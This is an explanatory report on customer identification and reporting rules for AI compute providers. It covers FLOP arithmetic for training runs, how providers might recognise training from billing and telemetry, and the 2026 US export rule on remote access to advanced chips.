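# Customer identification rules for compute providers and AI training on privately owned hardware

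## Renting and owning the computers that train AI models

Customer identification rules for compute providers require companies that rent out computing power, whether large cloud companies such as Amazon or specialists in AI chips, to find out who their customers are. Some of these rules also require a report or a licence when a customer uses a very large amount of computing power, such as to train an advanced AI model. A developer that trains on its own hardware has no provider, so nobody has a duty to identify it. The size of this gap depends on how much of the largest training takes place on developers' own machines, and on whether regulators can learn about those machines through reports, sales records, outside observation or inspections.

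### Training runs

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the parameters. For a language model, the program predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words of text. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. Engineers measure its size by the amount of arithmetic it involves, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second.

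*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one large training run at Meta in unusual detail. The model had 405 billion parameters, and the run had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, while the NVIDIA H100 chips that Meta used have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A single chip could not hold the model or train it in a reasonable time, so for most of the run Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. The eight chips in each server shared the arithmetic within a layer, and 16 servers each handled a different block of layers. Meta ran up to 128 copies at once on different portions of the text, for a total of up to 16,384 chips. After every step, the copies combined their adjustments over links that carry 400 gigabits per second, so that they all began the next step with the same parameters.

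This constant exchange is why a large run needs a cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. It also makes the job fragile. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a much smaller model on 480 chips, where the whole job had to restart from its last saved state whenever one chip failed. Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's 16,000. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of Meta's run, although automated recovery kept more than 90% of the time productive.

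Developers carry out many runs before the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that most of the computing goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, drawing on evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A legal threshold based on the FLOP of a single run therefore excludes most of a developer's research computing.

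### How chips and days add up to FLOP

Four quantities give the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast a chip can calculate when it never waits for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

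The data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100's peak speed as 2,000 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. According to a footnote, the speed is half that unless the chip can use "sparsity", a shortcut that skips over zeros in a suitably prepared model. NVIDIA's product page gives a more exact figure of 1,979 trillion, half of which is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP per second. Using the headline number would overstate the computation in an ordinary training run by a factor of two.

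Executive Order 14110, a US presidential order of 2023, required developers to report training runs once they reached 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is nearly 8,000 years on one chip or 90 days on a cluster of 32,000.

The 40% figure is realistic, since Meta reached between 38% and 43%. At Meta's speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the Llama 3 budget would take about 67 days of uninterrupted work on 16,384 chips. But the percentage can be higher. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips, and at that rate the 90-day example would take about 66 days.

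The choice of chip matters far more. For its 2026 chip, the Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit formats and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit formats, which are faster but less precise. Neither figure relies on the sparsity shortcut. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which is high for the 8-bit rows because a chip spends more of its time waiting for data when its arithmetic is faster.

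| Chip and number format | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 2.9 million | 32,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 1.4 million | 16,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 720,000 | 8,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 165,000 | 1,800 |

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. Such a site would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days using 16-bit formats. As chips improve, smaller installations can reach a fixed FLOP threshold, and these are harder to spot from outside.

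Large training runs often take up to 90 days, and runs have grown longer by around 30% a year over a decade, according to a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Runs are unlikely to last many years, because hardware and methods keep improving, and past a certain length a developer would do better to start later on better equipment. Epoch AI has used this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing.

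### Why regulators look to compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, sets out the case for regulating compute, starting from its link to what AI systems can do. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The price-performance of chips took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by building bigger clusters and spending more. They did so because a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow, a regularity known as a scaling law.

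A regulator who knows the size of a training run therefore has limited information about the model before anyone has tested it. Scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict whether a model can do a particular task. Better algorithms also achieve the same ability with fewer FLOP, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Sastry and colleagues accept both points and treat compute as a rough first filter.

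The main reason to regulate training, rather than wait and regulate the finished model's use, is that training is concentrated, while use can be spread across many machines. A single copy of a model runs on comparatively few chips, and copies can be transferred as files. If someone steals or publishes the parameters, a regulator has little hope of finding every machine that runs them.

Training has other ingredients besides compute, namely data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to govern. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that set compute apart:

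- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before one counts networking, storage and cooling, and it needs a large building.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can shut a user out, in the last resort by unplugging it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and they can do nothing comparable with talent.
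- Few firms make it. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) when the paper came out.

Detectability is the least reliable of the four. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its chips compute, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner might hide a site underground, or that developers might learn to spread a training run over many sites.

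Excludability is also limited because only whoever possesses the chips can deny a user access to them. A government can order a provider to turn away a customer, but when a developer possesses the chips, the government has to rely on the developer to cut off its own access.

### Four ways to hold the hardware

The first arrangement is outright ownership, in which the developer buys the chips, builds a data centre around them and runs them with its own staff. The chip seller knows what it delivered and the power company knows how much electricity the site draws, but nobody outside the company sees what the machines are doing. Few developers can afford ownership, though some of the largest can.

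In colocation, the developer owns the servers but places them in a building that someone else owns, powers and cools. The developer's own engineers run the machines, usually remotely. The landlord controls physical access and power, so it knows how much space and electricity the tenant uses and could cut the tenant off, but it normally has no access to the software. Hardware in a data centre may therefore belong to the building's owner or to a customer. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, accordingly refers to "data center owners or customers" exporting chips to a site abroad.

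A developer can also lease a whole site for years, and the contract determines who owns the chips. Some landlords supply only the building and power, and the tenant brings its own chips, which is colocation on a large scale. Others also buy and install the chips and give one tenant sole use of them. The two kinds of site look the same from outside. In the second kind, the landlord owns the hardware and often repairs it, while the tenant's engineers run the training. The landlord knows exactly how many chips there are and who has them, but need not see the tenant's code or data.

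Most people use "the cloud" to mean computers rented by the hour. The legal term is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), which covers rented processing, storage or networking on which the customer runs software of its own choice. The provider owns and maintains the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers already hold the numbers for the formula above, because they bill by the chip-hour. A provider also knows what type of chips the customer ordered and how it wanted them networked, but generally not what the customer is computing. Training a model and serving a finished one to users can both keep thousands of chips busy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

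### The know-your-customer check

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish and record who a customer is before serving them. They come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money anonymously. According to Egan and Heim, the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act require banks in the United States to run a customer identification program, assess the risk each customer poses, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A shell company can have genuine papers, so banks must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

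Experience in banking is not entirely encouraging. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

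Egan and Heim proposed extending the check to compute providers, mainly for two reasons. The first was a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips elsewhere and use them over the internet. They considered rentals easier to control than chip sales, because a provider can end a customer's access at any moment, while a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country. The second reason was domestic oversight. The government would learn who was training the most powerful models, and could later use providers as a checkpoint for safety rules.

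Under their scheme, a provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and run the check before the customer crossed a set threshold. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a broad statement of purpose, then verify them against official registries and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. With the threshold set at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, they expected the scheme to affect only a handful of customers.

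The analogy with banking is weakest for wealthy developers. A rich person can hardly avoid using banks, but a developer with enough capital can avoid compute providers by buying its own chips. Egan and Heim recognized this and suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own internal use, but they left the idea for further research.

The main US measures date from 2021 onwards. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, on 19 January 2021, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the 2024 identification proposal, a draft rule to put those checks into practice. It published the 2024 cluster-reporting proposal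 on 11 September 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. BIS published its AI Diffusion Rule that same month and announced in May 2025 that it was suspending enforcement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

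## Recognising a large training run on rented machines

A provider that has checked a customer's company papers, owners and bank account still does not know what the customer is using the machines for. A rule that treats large training runs differently from other work needs a way to recognise them, and only the provider and the customer can observe the machines.

### The training reports in the 2024 identification proposal

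The 2024 identification proposal would require US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, following a written procedure called a customer identification program. It would separately require them to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trains certain AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines these as any "large AI model" whose "potential capabilities" could serve "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

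To fall under the definition, a model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or similar activity, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities, trick people into giving up access or spread disinformation. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so.

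A provider could check almost none of this. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained and tested, but the report could be due before training begins. BIS therefore proposed that a model would also count if it met technical conditions that the Secretary of Commerce would publish separately and update as the technology changes. The proposal sets no numerical threshold, but it mentions the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, as one condition the Secretary might choose. Executive Order 14110 had set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what compute providers could do for AI regulation.

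The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition was so vague that it could capture every sufficiently large model. BIS received 522 comments on the proposal, some of which offered alternative definitions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS to proceed with only customer identification for now. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* pointed out that to monitor training, BIS would have to determine whether a model has the "potential capabilities" in question.

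The duty to report arises from a "covered transaction", meaning any transaction by or for a foreign person that results or could result in the training of such a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe the recipient will use them to train a covered model. A transaction can also become covered midway, if changes to the training procedure mean that a smaller project's model now meets the definition. In the last example, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in somebody else's building, and the company doing the training has to report.

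A provider must report a covered transaction once it has "knowledge" of it. BIS took this term from its export control rules, and being aware that a covered transaction is highly probable is enough to meet it. Officials may infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. A provider therefore could not escape the duty by refusing to look at its own billing records, but the reporting section does not require it to inspect what customers run. BIS asked commenters which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a covered model, so it had not settled how providers were to recognise such training.

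The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller, which buys capacity from a US provider and sells it on, would have the same 15 days to report to that provider. The provider would then have to file the reseller's report with the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. Answers to follow-up questions and corrections would each be due within 15 days.

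Besides the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses, each report would contain:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the type of AI chip
- the policies that protect the trained parameters from theft
- any security breach in the previous four years that exposed a model's parameters or source code

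Only the customer can say in advance how many operations a run will take or when it will finish. In practice, a report would consist largely of the customer's own declaration, which the provider would check against what the machines do.

The instruction to require these reports came from Executive Order 14110 and ended when the order was revoked. The proposal remains the most detailed US attempt to make providers report training runs, and any successor would also have to establish how to recognise such runs.

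### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and examined the privacy policies of several more. They sort the information a provider might use into five groups:

| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting |
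| Billing | Type and number of chips, network set-up, hours of use | Yes | The most the customer could have computed |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | How hard the machines work, and which ones work together |
| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Whether the pattern resembles training |
| Workload | Code, data, model design | No | What the customer is making |

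Billing records are the most dependable evidence, because a customer can hardly falsify how many chips it has reserved or how many hours it has used them. They can also suggest a large training run by themselves, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network is much more likely to be planning one than a customer who rents the same chips in scattered groups of eight.

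Power use and network traffic give a provider more detail about what a customer is running. During a large training run, the chips stay almost constantly busy, and the servers exchange data in regular patterns that reflect how the engineers divided the model among them. Little traffic goes to or from the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, has to send its answers out, and its load normally rises and falls with demand.

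How much a provider can measure inside a server depends on the type of rental. Usually the provider runs software underneath the customer's and can use it to read how busy the chips are. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, but the provider still controls the network.

Providers undertake not to look at a customer's code or data unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. A provider therefore cannot tell whether a customer is training a chatbot or a model of protein structures, or what text a model was trained on. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but no provider could have checked compliance from power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove individual facts of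 this kind without revealing anything else, but when they wrote, nobody had validated such methods in commercial use.

### From a reservation to a number of FLOP

A provider that knows which chips a customer rented, and for how many hours, can calculate what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the most computation the customer could have done across all its work. No single job can exceed this budget, so if it is below the reporting threshold, the provider can rule out a reportable training run without knowing anything about the software.

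Suppose a customer reserves 8,000 H100s for six months, or 182.5 days. In 16-bit formats each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying the number of chips by speed and time, with utilisation at 100%, gives:

8,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 182.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

The ceiling is above 10^26 FLOP, so the provider cannot use it alone to rule out a run of that size. But the customer would need 79% utilisation to reach the threshold. At 40%, the reservation would yield 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and even at ByteDance's 55.2% it would yield 7 × 10^25. A single 16-bit run on these machines would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

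The answer changes with the number format and the chip, as the table shows for the same 8,000 chips and six months.

| Chip and number format | Ceiling at 100% utilisation | Estimate at 40% utilisation | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 362 (not reached) |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 181 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 90 |
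| Rubin, 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 21 |

The customer would reach 10^26 operations less than two days before the reservation ends if it used H100s in 8-bit formats. The bill does not show which format the customer chose. Counters on the chips can record the instructions the chips run, but a provider with only billing records would have to ask the customer.

The calculation also assumes that the customer puts all six months into one job. A customer that ran ten equal experiments on Rubin chips in 16-bit formats would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no single experiment would come near the threshold. So a reservation by itself would probably not give a provider "knowledge" of a covered transaction, even though the transaction "could result in" one.

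Providers should be careful with rules of thumb. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the same arithmetic as above, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough for the run. A provider that screened customers using the 60,000-chip figure would miss smaller clusters that could complete it.

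### Telling training from other work

If the budget is large enough for a reportable run, the provider needs to know whether the customer is training a model. Inferring this from outward signs is called workload classification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as unsolved because a method had to protect customers' privacy and withstand customers' attempts to defeat it.

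The evidence at that time came mostly from research computing. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs in the MIT Supercloud dataset. They doubted that the figure would carry over to commercial providers, because researchers had mostly generated the examples themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use and on few types and sizes of machine. An error rate of 5% might also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

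Two tests from 2026 come closer to the question a regulator would ask. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips routinely provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from laptop hardware to the data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference (using a finished model). The other 185 included scientific computing, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

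Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured the electric current from outside the chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces from a single H200, sampling ten million times a second, while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step.

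Both results are encouraging, but neither test used more than eight chips at a time, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384. Recognition might be easier at that scale because a provider would have more evidence, above all the traffic between servers, but nobody can infer that from tests on a single machine. Accuracy also depends on the customer's cooperation. When Rahman and Tajdari tried workloads that they had disguised and that the classifier had not seen before, accuracy on the hardest kinds fell to between 43% and 87%.

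An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if large training runs are rare. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a provider applies it to 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. It would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so three flags in five would be wrong. Most runs in their dataset were training, so false alarms made up only a small share of the flags there.

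A provider can reduce false alarms by checking only customers whose budget is large enough for a reportable run. Heim and colleagues' procedure takes this approach. The provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model and collects examples of different workloads on each. It then verifies the identity of any customer who wants such a configuration and asks what the customer intends to do. It compares the answer with the automated classification and investigates where the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

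If customers declare what they will run, the provider has to detect when the machines do something else, rather than recognise every kind of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares detectors of this sort with a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training. If these detectors work, they may also stay useful for longer. The outward signs of training change whenever developers adopt new algorithms or chips, so a classifier that depends on past examples needs constant updating.

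Under the knowledge standard, a provider whose classifier flags a customer may have reason to believe that the customer is training a covered model, and would then have a duty to report. A competitor without a classifier might have no such duty. The clause on wilful avoidance narrows that difference, but without an explicit duty to classify, providers have some incentive to learn less about their customers.

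### What a threshold on one job measures

A threshold on the FLOP of a single run is practical because a provider can estimate the figure from information it already has, before the job is finished, and can leave nearly all its customers alone. Heim and colleagues add that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, tend to appear first in models that need a great deal of compute. Each generation typically takes about ten times the compute of the one before, so they expect a threshold slightly above today's models to catch the next generation comfortably.

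This argument assumes that models improve mainly through larger training runs, so improvements in algorithms weaken it. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the month of Executive Order 14110, would take an eighth of that in October 2026. The customer with 8,000 H100s could then train it in about 45 days at 40% utilisation, and even at full utilisation those chips would stay well under the threshold in that time. The Secretary could lower the threshold, and BIS planned for such updates, but a lower threshold would also cover more customers whose models are far from the frontier.

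A threshold based on pre-training compute can also miss large training runs that include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include this, but the condition it suggested was based on pre-training compute. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a pre-training threshold of 10^26 would miss the model.

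Redrafting the condition to cover every stage of training would be easy. Applying it would be harder, because someone would have to keep a running total for each model, while providers keep accounts for each customer. The rule would also have to specify whether the computation used to produce the model's attempts counts towards the total. Producing them involves the same kind of calculation as serving users, so a classifier might well misclassify much of the job as inference.

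The same wording is also too broad. If a model counts as large because of its pre-training, then under a literal reading, a foreign customer who downloads a very large published model and adjusts it slightly on a few rented chips is training a covered model. The provider would have no way to notice this.

The most basic challenge to the threshold is heavy use of finished models, which can take as much computation as training but doesn't count towards a training threshold. In training, a model processes a piece of text and then works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward part. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward part, so running it over three times as much text as it was trained on takes roughly the same computation as training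 it did.

That omission was easier to defend when running a model more only meant serving more users. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each problem, so part of its ability depends on computation after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a dependable boundary for regulation, and finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Denain and Wu also find that final training runs take only a minority of developers' research spending. If developers' other computing grows faster than these runs, a rule about one large job will cover a shrinking share of what they do with their chips.

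Heim and colleagues suggest supplementing FLOP with other indicators. Training indicators include the type of data and the model's architecture. Deployment indicators include how widely the system is used, what access it has to the outside world and how far it can act without supervision. All of these are more closely related to possible harm than FLOP is, but a provider can observe hardly any of them. A FLOP threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for asking a customer questions, but a poor way to define which models are dangerous.

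### Adding up records from several providers

A customer may spread its work over several providers, each of which sees only its own share. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to know the total, and the providers would first need to agree on whom the records describe, since one may have contracted with a subsidiary and another with its parent. The proposal's identification rules would help because they require the names of beneficial owners, defined as people who exercise substantial control over a customer or hold at least 25% of it.

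The records would also have to be comparable. As the 8,000-chip example shows, the same reservation can appear as 5 × 10^25 or 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP depending on the assumed utilisation. It would be safer for providers to share chip types, quantities and dates, and leave the calculation to the recipient. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed of the computing available to each customer as well as the running total. Every provider would need a reliable way to distinguish training from other work, or the combined figure would include both.

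Commercial and legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than technical ones. Providers compete with each other, and a customer's use of chips reveals much about its plans, so exchanging records directly raises antitrust concerns and puts trade secrets at risk. A government office could collect the records instead, or providers could use cryptographic methods that produce a total without revealing each provider's contribution. Heim and colleagues point out that few companies can supply enough compute for a large training run, which would keep any such arrangement small.

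The Bureau of Industry and Security envisaged a consortium of providers that would share data while protecting privacy. Its purpose was to detect malicious cyber activity, and the proposal does not mention adding up training compute. Membership would also have counted in favour of a provider seeking exemption from the customer identification program. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs, but it would no longer have to collect the standard identity records that make it possible to match customers across companies.

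Foreign providers are another problem. The proposal would cover US companies and foreign resellers of their services, but BIS explicitly excluded US providers' foreign subsidiaries. Records from Europe would also have to comply with European privacy law, under which the EU's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They acknowledge that governments have stronger shared reasons to stop terrorist financing than to monitor AI training, and that some may prefer to attract business with lighter rules.

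## Controls on renting chips to restricted-country companies

The customer checks now in force for compute providers come from export control, and they mostly don't require providers to recognise a training run. The November 2026 rule depends on how much computing capacity a data centre outside the United States provides and where the customer or its ultimate owner is headquartered. A data centre can establish both without knowing what the customer computes.

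The rule addresses the gap in chip export controls that Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023. As A&O Shearman notes, Chinese companies used it to rent capacity in other countries, including in Southeast Asia. The text of the rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives its aim as preventing such companies from using US chips to train advanced models. (Following Executive Order 14434, it uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

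### What triggers a licence

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, so new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) attaches its licence requirement to the chips rather than to the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies (National Law Review, 2026). Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever supported number format gives the highest result. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

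A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts, even if it rents from a data centre in Japan. A developer from an unrestricted country that trains its own models on its own chips does not meet this definition.

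The covered items are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and many never enter the United States. BIS claims jurisdiction over them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a controlled chip stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. A re-exporter who knows of a prohibited use also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little US content.

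The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that a digital link is enough if the sites share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's work between two of its buildings.

The test works less well against a customer that splits its work among providers. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. It would have 7,000 chips, but each provider would be below the threshold and might not know about the other nine. If the customer's software joined the sites into one system, BIS could argue that they were linked, but no provider would have the information to recognise this.

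It is also unclear whether computing power rented by several customers at one site should be added together. BIS refers in the preamble to computing power for "an entity", while the first National Law Review article describes the total as access for restricted-country "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s, their combined computing power would be over the threshold, but each company's share would be well below it. A cautious data centre operator would use the combined total.

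No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides applications case by case. It can also impose a licence requirement by informing a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted use.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s are enough to pass 12,000,000. The National Law Review article makes the same conversion for other chips:

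| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's 8-bit figure for the Rubin GPU, 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, gives a TPP of at least 140,000, so 86 of them would be enough. A threshold based on the number of chips would have allowed more computing power with each generation.

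The amount of training this allows follows from the formula for the size of a run. For 758 H100s in 16-bit formats at 40% utilisation over a year:

758 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 365 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A customer just below the threshold could therefore perform roughly 10^25 FLOP in a year. It would need about four years to match the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3, and more than ten to reach the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Using 8-bit formats could halve those times at the same utilisation.

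The threshold is also low compared with earlier export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. It also set quotas for whole countries, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, about 66 times the new threshold. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 758 H100s that reach the new threshold would draw about one megawatt before cooling, if 20,000 draw 25 megawatts.

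BIS could have set the threshold about ten times higher and still prevented training runs of 10^26 FLOP, since a customer would need some 8,000 H100s to complete one in a year. The lower figure makes sense if BIS also wants to limit other uses. In the preamble, it mentions running advanced models as well as training them, and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns. Two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory for a copy of Llama 3's largest model, so 758 chips could run 47 copies at once. A customer could also use them to run the experiments that take up most of a developer's computing, or to train smaller models, as LLM360 did with K2 on only 480 chips.

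The threshold measures capacity and has no time limit, so it does not correspond to a fixed amount of computation. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below it. Renting the same company 16,384 H100s for a single day would put the data centre above it, even though the year-long rental provides about 17 times as much computation. The rule is easy to apply because a data centre need only check the capacity it has promised, but the threshold is a poor guide to what a customer can train.

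### What a seller has to find out

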